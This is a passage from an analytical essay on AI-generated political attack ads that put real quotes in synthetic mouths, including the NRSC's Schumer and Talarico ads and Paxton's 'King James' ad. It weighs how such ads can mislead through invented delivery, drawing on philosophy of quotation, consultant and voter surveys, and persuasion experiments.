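Talarico's spokesman JT Ennis accused Republicans of "making deepfake AI videos to mislead Texans". In a different statement to the paper that first reported on the ad, he complained of "stale attacks", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). "Stale" was fair, since the posts were between five and 13 years old. Ennis did not dispute the posts or point to the six invented remarks in either statement, although the remarks were the easiest part of the ad to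 prove false.

### Paxton's "King James": real remarks in a new speech

Paxton's ad shows an AI-generated Talarico rewriting the Bible. The ad was out by September 8, 2026, the date of *Paxton Points to Talarico's Own Claims about God, Jesus* (Giatti, 2026). The campaign timed its release for the Republican convention in Dallas, according to the San Antonio Current. Paxton appears at the end and says he approved the message.

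Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026) transcribes most of the speech. The speech opens with "In the beginning, God was nonbinary, and he wasn't a Christian". God then creates six genders and sends the world a son who was "a radical feminist and never asked people to worship Him". The speaker then drops the biblical style and says, "Look, I always think of myself as a Christian who hates Christianity." A narrator says Talarico is wrong for Texas and, after Talarico adds that "America is not a Christian nation", says he is wrong for America too.

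FactCheck.org's *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity* (Gore, 2026) found that much of the ad's material was real. The ad repeats several statements Talarico made about religion and gender identity, but leaves out the context of some. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* reports that the ad also altered some of his wording. The table compares four of the ad's lines with what he said.

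| In the ad | Talarico's remark | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| God "was nonbinary" | "God is nonbinary", in a House speech, 2021 | The tense, to fit a creation story |
| God "wasn't a Christian" | "God is not a Christian", as Giatti's headline gives it | The tense |
| "Let there be six genders" | "Modern science" recognizes more than two biological sexes, and "in fact, there are six", in a committee hearing, April 2021 | "Sexes" became "genders", and God replaced science |
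| "a Christian who hates Christianity" | The same phrase, on a podcast, March 2021 | Nothing in the phrase, but his explanation is missing |

The line about six genders departs furthest from its source. At the hearing, Talarico asked the school sports bill's author how it would affect intersex children, whose bodies do not fit the usual definitions of male and female. He listed variations in the X and Y chromosomes and spoke of "six really common biological sexes", according to the Washington Examiner's *Talarico once said there are ‘six sexes’*. He concluded that sex "is a spectrum, and oftentimes can be very ambiguous". The ad turns this disputable claim about biology into a religious doctrine about gender and attributes it to God.

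Others had switched "sexes" to "genders" before Paxton's campaign did. The White House official Stephen Miller had asked in March which of the "six genders" Talarico was, and Trump had made a similar claim, according to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026). Talarico backed away from the remark on Fox News on September 9, and The Texas Tribune (2026) also described it as a statement that there are six genders. He could hardly have retreated from a remark that Paxton's campaign had made up, so the line was not pure invention.

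The ad quotes Talarico's phrase "a Christian who hates Christianity" but leaves out his explanation. The Advocate, citing the fact-checking site Snopes, reported that Talarico had said he kept returning to the faith because he found the teachings of Jesus more radical than any political or economic philosophy. Without that explanation, the phrase sounds like contempt for believers rather than a description of someone who is unhappy with his religion but stays in it.

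The Advocate traces some of the lines to their origins, but not the statements that Jesus was a radical feminist who never asked for worship, or that America is not a Christian nation. Pat Gray, the Blaze host who discussed the ad on his show, insisted that Talarico had "said all of those things", then added, "Just not right after each other."

Gray's qualification matters because combining the remarks changed their meaning. Talarico made them in a House speech, a committee hearing and a podcast, each time to a different audience and to make a different point. The ad joins them into one story, in which God's lack of gender leads to six human genders. Even Blaze Media, which welcomes the ad as a counterattack using Talarico's own words, calls it a "fictional monologue".

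That story depends on the biblical phrases. Counted the same way as before, the lines that Blaze Media transcribed come to 65 words, and 25 of those are adapted from scripture: "In the beginning" and "Let there be" from Genesis, and the sentence about God giving his only son from the Gospel of John. Deleting the scripture from Paxton's ad would leave fragments, because the campaign wrote the quotes into the new sentences, whereas the NRSC's ad would still have five intact posts without its six added remarks.

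The parody may help viewers recognize the skit, since few people would expect a Senate candidate to recite his own version of Genesis. But the last two lines aren't parody. "Look, I always think of myself as" sounds like the start of an interview answer, and the remark about America is a plain political statement. Someone who recognized the opening as a skit could still mistake the ending for real footage of Talarico discussing his beliefs.

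#### Replacing a real recording

The NRSC could argue that Schumer's interview existed only in print and that video needed a speaker. Paxton's campaign had less of an excuse, because Talarico made the remark about hating Christianity on a podcast, and the Republican National Committee's research team had circulated the audio in June, according to The Washington Times (2026). The campaign could have played that audio, which would have let voters hear whether he sounded rueful, joking or angry, but it used a synthetic voice instead. Talarico also made his remarks about God and about six sexes aloud in public. The Advocate asked the campaign why it had not used authentic video with the words in context, but got no reply.

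Real recordings would not have guaranteed a fair ad. An earlier Paxton ad used six genuine clips, and the Dallas Observer judged that one in particular, in which Talarico says "I love the trans children," was taken out of context. An interviewer had asked him to name something he loved other than family or friends, and he mentioned the children "who showed up yesterday at the State Capitol to advocate for their humanity". But the campaign needed a synthetic Talarico to change "sexes" to "genders" and to bring God into a sentence about science, because editing real clips could do neither.

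Ennis told the San Antonio Current that Paxton's side was using deepfakes "to literally put words in James' mouth". He was right about the scripture and the altered wording, but not about "a Christian who hates Christianity", which Talarico had said himself. Gray's claim that Talarico said "all of those things" is also inaccurate, because Talarico never said that God created six genders.

### Ads with invented words

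In other ads, the makers invented most or all of the words. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick of Texas posted one over Labor Day weekend in 2026 in which a synthetic Talarico eats tofu at a college football game and asks why the "12th Man", the name for Texas A&M's fans, has to be so gendered. Vikki Goodwin, Patrick's Democratic opponent, appears at another game and proposes taxes on brisket and happiness. The San Antonio Current describes the clips as phony, and the jokes do not depend on anyone having said these things.

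The Citizens for Sanity ads about Talarico also consist mainly of invented words, with some real fragments. Tuquero found that the parody song's lyric about "changing the gender of all your offspring" misstates Talarico's position. Talarico had said in a June 8 interview that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. The street preacher ad correctly quotes "God is nonbinary" on a sign. Its synthetic Talarico then says that Jesus "helped me reckon with my whiteness, my masculinity".

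Those last words also have a source. The NRSC's *The ‘TransQueer Latinx’ theologian who ‘continues to inspire’ James Talarico* quotes Talarico telling the theologian Roberto Che Henderson-Espinoza, "My whiteness, my masculinity, all those things limit my imagination". He then thanked Henderson-Espinoza for a book that helped him with this. Citizens for Sanity kept four of his words, credited Jesus instead of the book and wrote the rest of the sentence itself. Another of the group's ads shows him rolling out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" for a group of armed men at the border. The real Talarico had compared the border to a front porch with a welcome mat and "a lock on the door", but the ad left out the lock.

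The preacher ad and Paxton's ad both have Talarico call Jesus a radical feminist. Both also mix recognizable phrases with new text, though Paxton's ad uses more of Talarico's own material.

Whether the words are real also has little to do with how realistic the video looks. On the eve of the 2025 shutdown, Trump posted a video in which an AI-generated Schumer swears and says that "nobody likes Democrats anymore". The words were invented, and NPR's reporters considered earlier fakes of this kind easy to spot. The NRSC's Schumer video used a real quote and was much more convincing.

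Some cases involve no quote. In Georgia, Representative Mike Collins's Senate campaign has made deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff, and in one case it altered a rally photo to make Ossoff's supporters look like gang members, according to Flugrath. The Massachusetts radio spot that cloned Governor Maura Healey's voice would count as a real-quote deepfake only if someone traced its script to things she had said or written.

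### The three ads compared

| | Schumer (NRSC, October 2025) | Talarico (NRSC, March 2026) | "King James" (Paxton, September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real words** | One sentence from a print article | Five posts, or 143 of 173 spoken words | Remarks from a House speech, a committee hearing and a podcast, among others |
| **Missing context** | His explanation that Democrats had planned ahead | The mass shootings, the government report and the argument about online propaganda | The question about intersex children and his reasons for staying a Christian |
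| **Changed wording** | None | None in the posts, though an off-screen voice repeats "white men" without "radicalized" | "Is" became "was", "sexes" became "genders", and God replaced science |
| **Added commentary** | None from the synthetic Schumer, but the narrator says that Democrats "love it" | Six remarks, or 30 words, that no source supports | Biblical phrases, 25 of the 65 transcribed words, which join the remarks into one story |
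| **Invented delivery** | Repetition and grins in a Senate hallway | A fond reading to the camera, with praise for his own posts | A continuous sermon, in place of at least one existing recording |

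## Can an ad deceive when the words are true?

An ad can deceive with accurate quotes because viewers may conclude that the politician said the words on camera, recently and in that tone of voice, even if none of this is true. Defenders of real-quote deepfakes still have serious arguments, including that such mistakes hardly matter to a voter who has learned what the politician really thinks.

### What viewers may believe after watching

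An *implied claim* is something an ad leads viewers to believe without stating it. The table lists five beliefs that viewers might form when they see a politician appear to deliver a real quote, and checks them against the NRSC's two ads. It excludes the remarks that the NRSC added to Talarico's posts.

| What a viewer may believe | Schumer ad | Talarico ad |
|---|---|---|
| He holds this view | Mostly true. He thought the shutdown was going well for Democrats, but nothing in his answer shows that he enjoyed its effects | Partly true. In 2026 he stood by the principles but said he would have put them differently |
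| He said these words | True. He said them to Punchbowl News | True if posting counts as saying |
| He said them aloud on camera | False | False of the posts, though he did say "God is nonbinary" in a House speech |
| He said them in this manner | Unsupported. The article gives no sign of a grin | False. He typed the posts, so they had no manner of speaking |
| He said them recently | Roughly true. The article was eight days old | False. The posts were five to 13 years old |

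A verbatim quote guarantees only that the politician said or wrote the words. It may not reflect his view if it is taken out of context or if he has since changed his mind. Anyone who believes a real-quote deepfake shows him saying the words is mistaken, because the footage is fabricated by definition.

Schumer's manner is a slightly different matter because, for all the public knows, he could have been grinning when he talked to Punchbowl. But then the NRSC would only have guessed right, since it had no more evidence of his expression than any other reader of the article.

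Even a viewer who knows the footage is synthetic can be wrong about how the words were spoken. People are used to re-enactments in documentaries and courtrooms, and they expect whoever stages them to have some idea of what happened. Someone who reads "AI GENERATED" in the corner may well assume that the NRSC has re-created how Schumer sounded.

Viewers could naturally mistake the clip in the Schumer ad for footage of him answering a question, because the narration introduces it that way. According to a column in The Washington Times (2025), the narrator begins, "When asked about the government shutdown, Schumer said …", and then the AI-generated Schumer speaks.

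### The case for real-quote deepfakes

Politicians choose what to post and what to tell reporters, and voters are entitled to judge them by it. A written post may be better evidence of someone's views than a spoken remark, since the author had time to reconsider before publishing. Few voters read Punchbowl News, which covers Congress in detail, but more than 1.8 million people had watched the Schumer video on X alone by early November 2025, according to the same column. If campaigns could make videos only from filmed remarks, politicians could keep their awkward opinions off television by confining them to print.

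Every ad that reads a quote aloud adds its own delivery. Narrators have read opponents' words in sinister voices for decades, and hardly anyone calls that fraud. When the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the industry's trade body, surveyed its members in March 2026, one Republican respondent wrote that "AI dramatizations are ethically no different than actors" (AAPC, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting*, 2026). The respondent was complaining that state deepfake laws restrict long-standing advertising techniques simply because they now involve AI. On this view, an AI label tells viewers that they are watching a dramatization.

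The best argument in defense of these ads is that the remaining mistakes are trivial. Suppose a voter wrongly thinks that Schumer made his remark into a camera. She still knows what he thinks about the shutdown, and she would presumably have judged him the same way if she had read the article. She is like someone who reads an authentic letter and thinks it was handwritten when it was typed. Siwei Lyu's mild view of the 2023 Trump voice ad rested on similar reasoning.

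The comparison with a typed letter works only if delivery conveys nothing voters care about. The delivery of Schumer's sentence conveys a good deal, because it determines whether he seems to be reassuring colleagues or gloating. Voters judge politicians on character as well as positions, and they learn much of what they know about character from how politicians say things.

Defenders of the ad also say that video makes the quote more vivid. In his Washington Times column, the radio producer Dean Karayanis argues that the AI version has "far greater impact" than a traditional reading would have had. Some of that impact may come simply from the attention a moving picture attracts, which is no more objectionable than printing a quote in large type. But if some of it comes from the grin, the NRSC is persuading voters with something Schumer is not known to have done. Karayanis himself warned that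 makers can add subtext through details such as bloodshot eyes or a sweaty upper lip. A campaign that wanted only attention could have given its synthetic Schumer a neutral expression, which would still have been a choice, but a much less suggestive one.

### Why an actor is different

In *Quotations as Demonstrations* (1990), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued that people who quote someone are giving a selective demonstration of what that person did. A woman who quotes her boss at dinner might imitate his words and his whine but leave out his accent. Her listeners don't expect a complete copy. Clark and Gerrig divided what a demonstrator does into four parts, which an attack ad with a narrator can illustrate:

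- The *depictive* part represents the original. Here it is the wording of the quote.
- The *supportive* part makes the demonstration possible without representing anything. Somebody's voice has to read the words, and the narrator's will do.
- The *annotative* part is the demonstrator's comment on the original, such as a menacing tone.
- The *incidental* part is whatever is left over, such as the narrator's slight cold.

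To understand the quote, listeners have to separate the politician's words from the ad makers' comment on them. This is easy with a narrator, because the voice plainly isn't the politician's. In the Schumer ad, the grin is also the makers' comment, but it appears on Schumer's face and looks like part of what he did, so viewers who don't recognize it as a comment can hardly discount it.

The Republican consultant was therefore right that AI is not the essential problem. An impersonator indistinguishable from Schumer, filmed in a Senate hallway without a disclaimer, would mislead viewers in the same way. Ordinary actors and comedians don't, because viewers know who is performing. Viewers could also recognize a synthetic Schumer as a performance if he were a puppet or a crude cartoon. The mock scripture in Paxton's "King James" ad helps signal that the ad is a performance, at least until the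 parody stops.

Clark and Gerrig's theory also weakens the defence that these are the politician's "own words". They rejected the assumption that a quotation has to be a word-for-word copy, and listed other things it can depict, including the speaker's delivery and what the speaker was doing by saying the words. A quotation can therefore get the wording right and still get other things wrong. According to the linguist Etsuko Oishi's *Speech act theory of quotation* (2025), a person who hears a direct quotation revives the original speaker's act in the present situation by understanding the force of the original words. "Every day gets better for us" could revive an act of reassuring or gloating, and the NRSC's animation makes gloating a much more likely interpretation.

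### Whether a label can close the gap

With a clear enough label, an AI likeness could work much like an actor reading the quotes. Megan Sullivan, a partner at the consulting firm GtP Media, doubted that the NRSC would accept such a label. She told the Reed Awards panel that the ad's makers were happy to say "He really said it in print", but wouldn't have made the ad if they had been forced to label it properly, according to Campaigns & Elections. The NRSC's later Talarico ad is partial evidence against her, since its narrator announces "a dramatic reading" of tweets, but its AI label was still faint for most of the ad.

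The "AI GENERATED" notice on the Schumer ad doesn't separate the real quote from the invented expression, so making it larger would not be enough. A more useful caption would have been "AI re-enactment of a remark to Punchbowl News. Voice and expression invented." That would address most of the objection that the ad is deceptive, but it would also make the ad much less effective. Labels can create doubts as well as remove them, judging by the title of Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*.

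### Misleading people without lying

If critics call the Schumer video a lie, the NRSC can reply that it said nothing false. The philosopher Jennifer Saul examined this kind of reply in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). On her account, people lie, roughly, when they say something they believe to be false in a setting where they are vouching for its truth. They mislead when they get the audience to believe something false by other means, such as a true statement with a false implication.

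In one of Saul's examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, he truthfully says he didn't. If he had said the food was safe, he would have lied, but it is hard to see how avoiding the lie makes him less wicked. Saul concludes that deliberately misleading someone is generally no better than lying to them.

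"These are Chuck Schumer's own words" resembles George's answer in that it is true but answers a narrower question than the one critics are asking, which is about the face and the voice. But George intends Frieda to misunderstand him, while the NRSC's intentions are open to dispute because of its disclosures. An ad can mislead viewers whatever its makers intended, and a campaign has less of an excuse if it keeps running the ad after learning that viewers are misled.

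Saul allows for exceptions in special settings such as courtrooms, where a lawyer's job is to press evasive witnesses. A consultant could argue that elections are adversarial too, and that Schumer can respond. But viewers can't cross-examine a 30-second video, and many will never see his response.

The ad's makers also arguably did more than imply something. The narrator begins a sentence with "Schumer said", and the synthetic clip completes it. The sentence is true if the clip is meant to quote only Schumer's words, but if it is also meant to show how he said them, the narrator has asserted something for which the NRSC had no evidence. Viewers can't tell from the ad which reading is intended, and the NRSC can claim the innocent one when challenged.

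### Real footage and the value of a recording

Nicolas Magalhaes, vice president of video creative at the firm SBDigital, told the same panel that people had been "clipping what people said and remixing it" for a very long time, but added, "At least they actually spoke those words". He felt that the newer AI technique was losing something, but admitted he did not know what rule would prevent it.

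Schumer said the quoted words to a reporter, but the NRSC had no recording of him saying them. A genuine recording can also mislead. Karayanis recalls a 1995 ad by the AFL-CIO, the labor federation, in which an elderly person praised Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The ad then cut to the House Speaker, Newt Gingrich, predicting that "it's going to wither on the vine". His full remarks show that "it" meant the agency that ran Medicare. Viewers saw and heard the real Gingrich but got a false idea of his position. A synthetic politician who recited a fair quote in full could easily leave voters better informed than this ad did.

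But hostile editing leaves an original behind. Anyone who doubted the AFL-CIO's version could check what Gingrich had said. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2020) explains why this matters. She argues that recordings regulate *testimony*, the passing on of knowledge by say-so, in two ways. They can correct it after the event, as when a tape from June 1972 exposed Richard Nixon's denials about the Watergate cover-up and those of the aides who had vouched for him. They also influence people in advance, because anyone who might be recorded has a reason to be truthful and careful.

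The public learned of Schumer's sentence from journalists who reported that he had said it. An authentic recording would have let people check separately whether the quote was accurate and hear how he had sounded. The NRSC's video looks like such a recording but adds no evidence, because its makers took the words from the article and invented the rest. A voter who thinks "I read that he said it, and now I've seen him say it" is counting the same evidence twice.

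Synthetic versions of real quotes could also make authentic recordings easier to deny. Rini describes how a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, of sexual harassment in 2018. She had recorded him on her phone, but Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon had to resign. Voice clones make such excuses more plausible, especially for a politician whose opponents have already published a convincing imitation of him.

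This larger worry is less certain than the worry about manner. Rini was writing mainly about deepfakes of things that people never said or did, whereas anyone can still check a real quote against the article or post. *Deepfakes and Democracy* (2025) argues against her pessimism about deepfakes' effect on elections. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, points out that technical quality alone does not determine whether people believe visual misinformation. A viewer who sees a Republican committee's logo may be suspicious of anything Schumer appears to do, however lifelike he looks. One labeled ad probably does little damage to trust in recordings generally, even if it badly misrepresents the man in it.

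### A performance the politician never chose

Some objections would apply even if every viewer recognized the fake. Magalhaes found the Schumer video particularly problematic because the NRSC had used the senator's likeness and voice without permission, and he feared that people could lose "the credibility of your own voice". Schumer chose to make the remark to Punchbowl, but not to repeat it in a Senate hallway for a Republican ad.

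Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, define deepfakes as altered recordings that create "misleading evidence of events that never took place". In a real-quote deepfake, the performance is the event that never took place. They also describe a harm they call *illocutionary wronging*, in which a deepfake forces its target to make unwanted statements to correct the false impression. A real quote makes this correction unusually awkward, because a politician who replies "I never said it like that" concedes that he said it and repeats the damaging remark to people who may have missed the ad. This may be one reason Talarico's spokesman attacked the NRSC's use of deepfakes without discussing the posts.

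Politicians don't consent to cartoons, impressions or hostile biographies either, but a cartoonist doesn't make it look as if the politician drew the cartoon. The lack of permission matters most when viewers believe the politician really gave the performance, which is again a matter of deception. Santa Clara University's *AI Fuels a New Wave of Political Lies* makes this connection. It accepts that Schumer's quote is accurate but calls the picture of him grinning "completely fabricated", and objects that such creative licence confuses the electorate about what is real.

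### The Bourdain documentary

*Roadrunner*, Morgan Neville's 2021 documentary about the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, who died in 2018, is a test of these arguments that involves no election or hostile motive. Neville told Helen Rosner of The New Yorker that he had wanted Bourdain's voice for three quotations that had never been recorded, and had a software company clone it from about a dozen hours of audio. One quotation came from an email to a friend, the artist David Choe, in which Bourdain asked whether Choe was happy.

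In the film, Choe begins reading the email aloud, and then his voice gives way to what sounds like Bourdain's. The scene illustrates both sides of the argument about actors. While Choe reads, the audience knows that Bourdain wrote the words and that the tone is Choe's. When the clone takes over, the words are still Bourdain's, but the audience has every reason to think he once said them in that voice. The film also uses a lot of real Bourdain narration, and Neville told Rosner that viewers would not be able to pick out the other synthetic lines.

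Hany Farid judged this "not obviously misleading". That seems right about Bourdain's views but too generous about the recording, because viewers who thought they were hearing Bourdain were mistaken and the film gave them no way of finding out. The tone also mattered, because people who knew how Bourdain had died were listening to this question for signs of his state of mind.

Neville said he had wanted to make Bourdain's words come alive, much as the NRSC said it was visualizing Schumer's. His intentions were clearly kinder, but the reading was still invented and could not serve as evidence. He also said that he had approval from Bourdain's side. Ottavia Busia, who had been married to Bourdain, publicly denied that she was the one who said he would have been "cool with that".

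In other respects, the political ads are easier to defend. Schumer and Talarico made their remarks in public, while Bourdain had written to a friend. Audiences expect authentic material in a documentary but distortion in an attack ad. The NRSC also labeled its videos, though faintly. But the ads made their synthetic speakers smirk or congratulate themselves, and Neville did not do this with Bourdain.

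### What political consultants think

The AAPC has twice asked its members to judge almost exactly this practice. The surveys described an ad that uses AI to create a realistic audio recording of a candidate reading a quote from a printed article, which the candidate had never been recorded saying aloud. Members judged the ad both with and without a disclosure. The first survey reached 200 current or lapsed members in April and May 2025, according to AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025), and the second reached 213 members from March 7 to 15, 2026. The percentages in the table don't add up to 100 because they leave out people who said it depends or didn't know.

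| Respondents | Disclosed: ethical | Disclosed: unethical | Not disclosed: ethical | Not disclosed: unethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2025 | 42% | 46% | 10% | 84% |
| All, 2026 | 48% | 40% | 14% | 76% |
| Democrats, 2026 | 45% | 45% | 13% | 81% |
| Republicans, 2026 | 48% | 36% | 19% | 68% |
| Daily AI users, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 17% | 70% |
| Less frequent or non-users, 2026 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 84% |

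In 2026, disclosure nearly halved the share of consultants who called the recording unethical. The rise from 42% to 48% between the two years could easily be chance in samples of this size. The parties differ less than one might expect, given that Republican committees made the best-known ads. Consultants differ more by how often they use AI, with a 17-point gap in approval of disclosed recordings. Republicans are more likely to use AI every day (64%, against 49% of Democrats), so familiarity may explain some of the difference between the parties.

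The 2025 results also suggest that members objected to more than undisclosed AI use. Only 55% thought it unethical to generate an entire ad with AI without disclosing it, compared with 84% for an undisclosed AI recording of a real quote. The 84% figure was closer to the 90% who objected to undisclosed edits that change the context of a picture, such as adding a crowd to an event. One consultant interviewed that year was most worried about deepfakes that look real but have "no basis in reality". A real quote has some basis in reality, which may be why opinion on the disclosed version was so evenly split.

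The question only partly matches the NRSC's ads. It mentions only audio, so respondents were not asked to consider a grinning face, and it does not say that the candidate is an opponent. Some may have imagined a campaign voicing its own candidate's newspaper interview. Approval would probably have been lower for a video attacking an opponent. The question also did not specify the form of disclosure. The AAPC Foundation's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025) found a consensus among members that ads should disclose generative content but continuing uncertainty about how.

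The AAPC's official position is stricter than many of its members' opinions. Its *Policy Statement on Generative AI* (2023) prohibits deepfakes under the association's code of ethics, makes ads that contain them ineligible for its awards and warns that a disclaimer is no defence. But it defines a deepfake as near-realistic synthetic material "intended to lead voters to deceptive conclusions alternative to reality". The NRSC could argue that Schumer's real words don't lead voters to such a conclusion, and a critic could reply that the grin does. The policy also promises to stand by members who produce satire with "truthful and accurate images and quotes", but in a real-quote deepfake only the quote is accurate.

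Despite the ban, a Democratic consultant who had judged the 2026 Pollies, the AAPC's awards, reported in that year's survey seeing entries that used generative AI "to create falsified video content of opposing candidates". The consultant did not say whether the words were real or whether any of the entries won.

A National Democratic Training Committee course warns candidates against fake videos of opponents because they undermine "democratic discourse and voter trust", according to *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026). That reason would also apply to videos with real quotes, although Shuham does not report that the course discusses them.

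### What voters were asked

Voters are far less forgiving than consultants, at least about invented words. The AAPC Foundation polled 1,568 likely voters before the 2026 midterms, and 95% said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* that 93% still objected when the video carried a disclosure. Shuham adds that about nine in ten called it "completely unacceptable" with or without a disclosure.

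Neither Greenwood nor Shuham reports a question about real quotes, so the 95% figure can't be used to judge the Schumer ad. The wording is also ambiguous. Schumer did say his sentence, though not on camera, but Talarico typed his posts, and a respondent could reasonably decide that he never "said" them.

The poll also asked about a campaign that uses AI to imitate its own candidate's voice, which comes closer to separating objections to the voice from objections to the words. Among voters, 84% found this unacceptable, and 80% did even with disclosure. A campaign would normally have its candidate's consent and no reason to misquote him. If most voters still dislike the synthetic voice, they would probably also dislike an opponent using one without permission to read a real quote. Disclosure lowered voters' disapproval by only four points, but it lowered consultants' disapproval of a synthetic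 recording of a printed quote by 36 points. The questions differ, but consultants who expect a label to make these ads acceptable to voters may be judging by their own reactions.

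## Does seeing and hearing a quote change what voters think, compared with reading it?

Seeing and hearing a quote probably changes what voters think a little compared with reading it, although nobody seems to have tested this with a deepfake of someone saying a real quote. People who watch a political video are noticeably surer that the speaker said the words than people who read a transcript, but only slightly more likely to agree with the message. The way someone delivers a line also affects what listeners think of the speaker. But a synthetic speaker can be less credible than a real one.

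The unnamed source who defended the NRSC's Talarico ad was more confident. In a story carried by KEYT, a California television station, the source called AI a "consistently effective" way to highlight opponents' statements. Reuters also reported that the ads appeared to work, citing strategists, experts and a 2025 study of how deepfake misinformation affects opinions. But Schumer's remark and Talarico's posts could have hurt them in plain type too, so the effect of using AI is only whatever the synthetic performance adds to the words.

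### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign people to one of three versions of the same authentic quote. One group would read it on screen, another would hear a narrator read it, and the third would watch an AI-generated likeness of the politician say it. Researchers would then ask everyone whether the politician said the words, whether he said them on camera, how he seemed to feel about them, and whether they would vote for him.

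Comparing people who read the quote with people who hear a narrator read it would show what hearing the words adds. Comparing the narrator's audience with people who watch the AI-generated likeness would show what the fabricated recording adds. The likeness would need at least two deliveries, such as one grave and one grinning. If it only grinned, nobody could tell whether viewers were responding to Schumer's expression or to seeing him talk.

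No experiment has turned up that compares watching an AI-generated video of a real quote with reading the quote, even though researchers have studied deepfakes a good deal. One meta-analysis by Seok Kang and Kayla Valadez covered 24 experiments with more than 20,000 participants in 10 countries, according to UT San Antonio, where Kang teaches. The evidence on real quotes is therefore indirect, and each relevant study covers only part of the comparison.

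### Video against a transcript

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these studies, *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. They separated whether viewers believe an event happened from whether it changes their minds, two questions that people often confuse. For example, someone can be certain that Senator Bernie Sanders called for free public college and still think it a bad idea.

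The researchers ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans. The first used 48 professionally made political ads, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each message in a random selection, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript or received nothing. Those who watched or read the message rated how sure they were that the speaker had made the claim. Everyone rated how much they agreed with it.

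The differences in the table are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Each true effect has a 95% probability of lying within the range in brackets, according to the researchers' model.

| Comparison | Political ads (4,266 people) | Covid-19 clips (3,343 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened: video against transcript | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.30) | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) |
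| Agreement with the message: video against transcript | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) |
| Willingness to share: video against transcript | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.10) | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) |
| Agreement with the message: transcript against nothing | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.11) | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) |

Video therefore increased belief about three times as much as it increased agreement. Even the largest effect any clip had on agreement was smaller than the smallest effect any clip had on belief. Age, party and political knowledge made little difference. The last row also matters for real quotes, because it shows that plain text changed people's minds and that video added about the same amount again.

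These results count against the idea that turning a quote into a video makes it far more powerful, but they do not directly predict how the Schumer ad would affect voters. Wittenberg and colleagues measured whether people came to agree with the speaker's claim, whereas the NRSC wanted viewers to think worse of Schumer for saying that every day was getting better, not to agree with him. The experiments did not measure opinions of the speakers, and delivery could easily affect those more than it affects opinions about the minimum wage.

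The transcripts also described the main visual details. Printed quotes leave out details such as a grin, so the difference between a bare quote and a video might be larger than the one the researchers measured. The researchers noted that they might also have overestimated the difference, since a well-written article may persuade people better than a transcript does.

Participants also had to pay attention, whereas people on a social media feed may stop for a moving face and scroll past a block of text. If so, video would reach more of them even if it persuaded each one only slightly better. This is probably the best argument for the NRSC's claim of effectiveness, although it would apply equally to a video with a narrator. The researchers measured reactions immediately afterwards and used only authentic clips, leaving deepfakes to later work.

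Effects this small are hard to detect. An experiment with two groups would need about 2,450 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. A study of real-quote deepfakes with a few hundred participants could miss an effect as large as the one for ordinary political video.

### The same words in a different voice

The closest experiment to a direct test is in *The Humanizing Voice* (Schroeder, Kardas and Epley, 2017). The researchers recorded eight ordinary voters explaining which candidate they supported in the 2016 presidential primaries. Another 632 people heard one of these recordings, heard a computer voice read the transcript, or read the transcript themselves. The researchers told the computer-voice group that somebody else was reading the speaker's words aloud, which made that voice something like the narrator in an attack ad.

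Participants then rated the speaker from −3 to 3 on two scales, one for traits related to thinking, such as being rational and refined, and one for warmth and emotional depth. The table shows the averages for participants who did not favor the speaker's candidate.

| How participants received the words | Thinking | Warmth and emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's own voice | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Computer voice | 0.49 | −0.04 |
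| Transcript | 0.28 | 0.41 |

People who heard the real voice rated the speaker's mind more highly than people who read the same words. Ratings for the computer voice fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. But the speaker seemed clearly colder in the computer voice than in the real voice or in text. The computer voices were flat, varying in pitch less than half as much as the real ones. Current voice clones are far more expressive than the 2016 software, but an ad maker who wanted an opponent to seem cold could still choose a flat reading.

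Schroeder and colleagues also measured persuasion in another experiment, with 607 participants. Those who disagreed with a speaker said they were somewhat more persuaded when they heard the speaker than when they read the arguments (an average of 2.49 versus 2.10 on a scale from 0 to 6). Seeing the speaker as well made no significant difference.

These findings suggest that attack ads could backfire when they let voters hear an opponent, because hearing opponents made them seem more intelligent and more persuasive. But the speakers in the experiment were doing their best to explain themselves to a stranger. In a hostile deepfake, people who want the politician to look bad control how he looks and sounds, and the experiment provides little evidence about how voters would respond to that.

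Damann, Knox and Lucas (2024), in *A Framework for Studying Causal Effects of Speech Style*, searched 100 speeches by Barack Obama and Mitt Romney from the 2012 presidential campaign for lines that the candidates had used more than once, and selected 29 pairs with identical or nearly identical wording. They had 773 voters read, hear or watch both versions and choose between them on eight questions, such as which one made them feel prouder or sounded more like a strong leader.

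On November 1, 2012, Obama said the same sentence, beginning "Let's put Americans back to work", to audiences in Colorado and Wisconsin. His delivery was deliberate in Colorado and emphatic in Wisconsin. Among voters who watched both videos, 72% thought the emphatic version was more consistent with strong leadership and 76% said it made them prouder. If delivery had made no difference, both figures should have been close to 50%.

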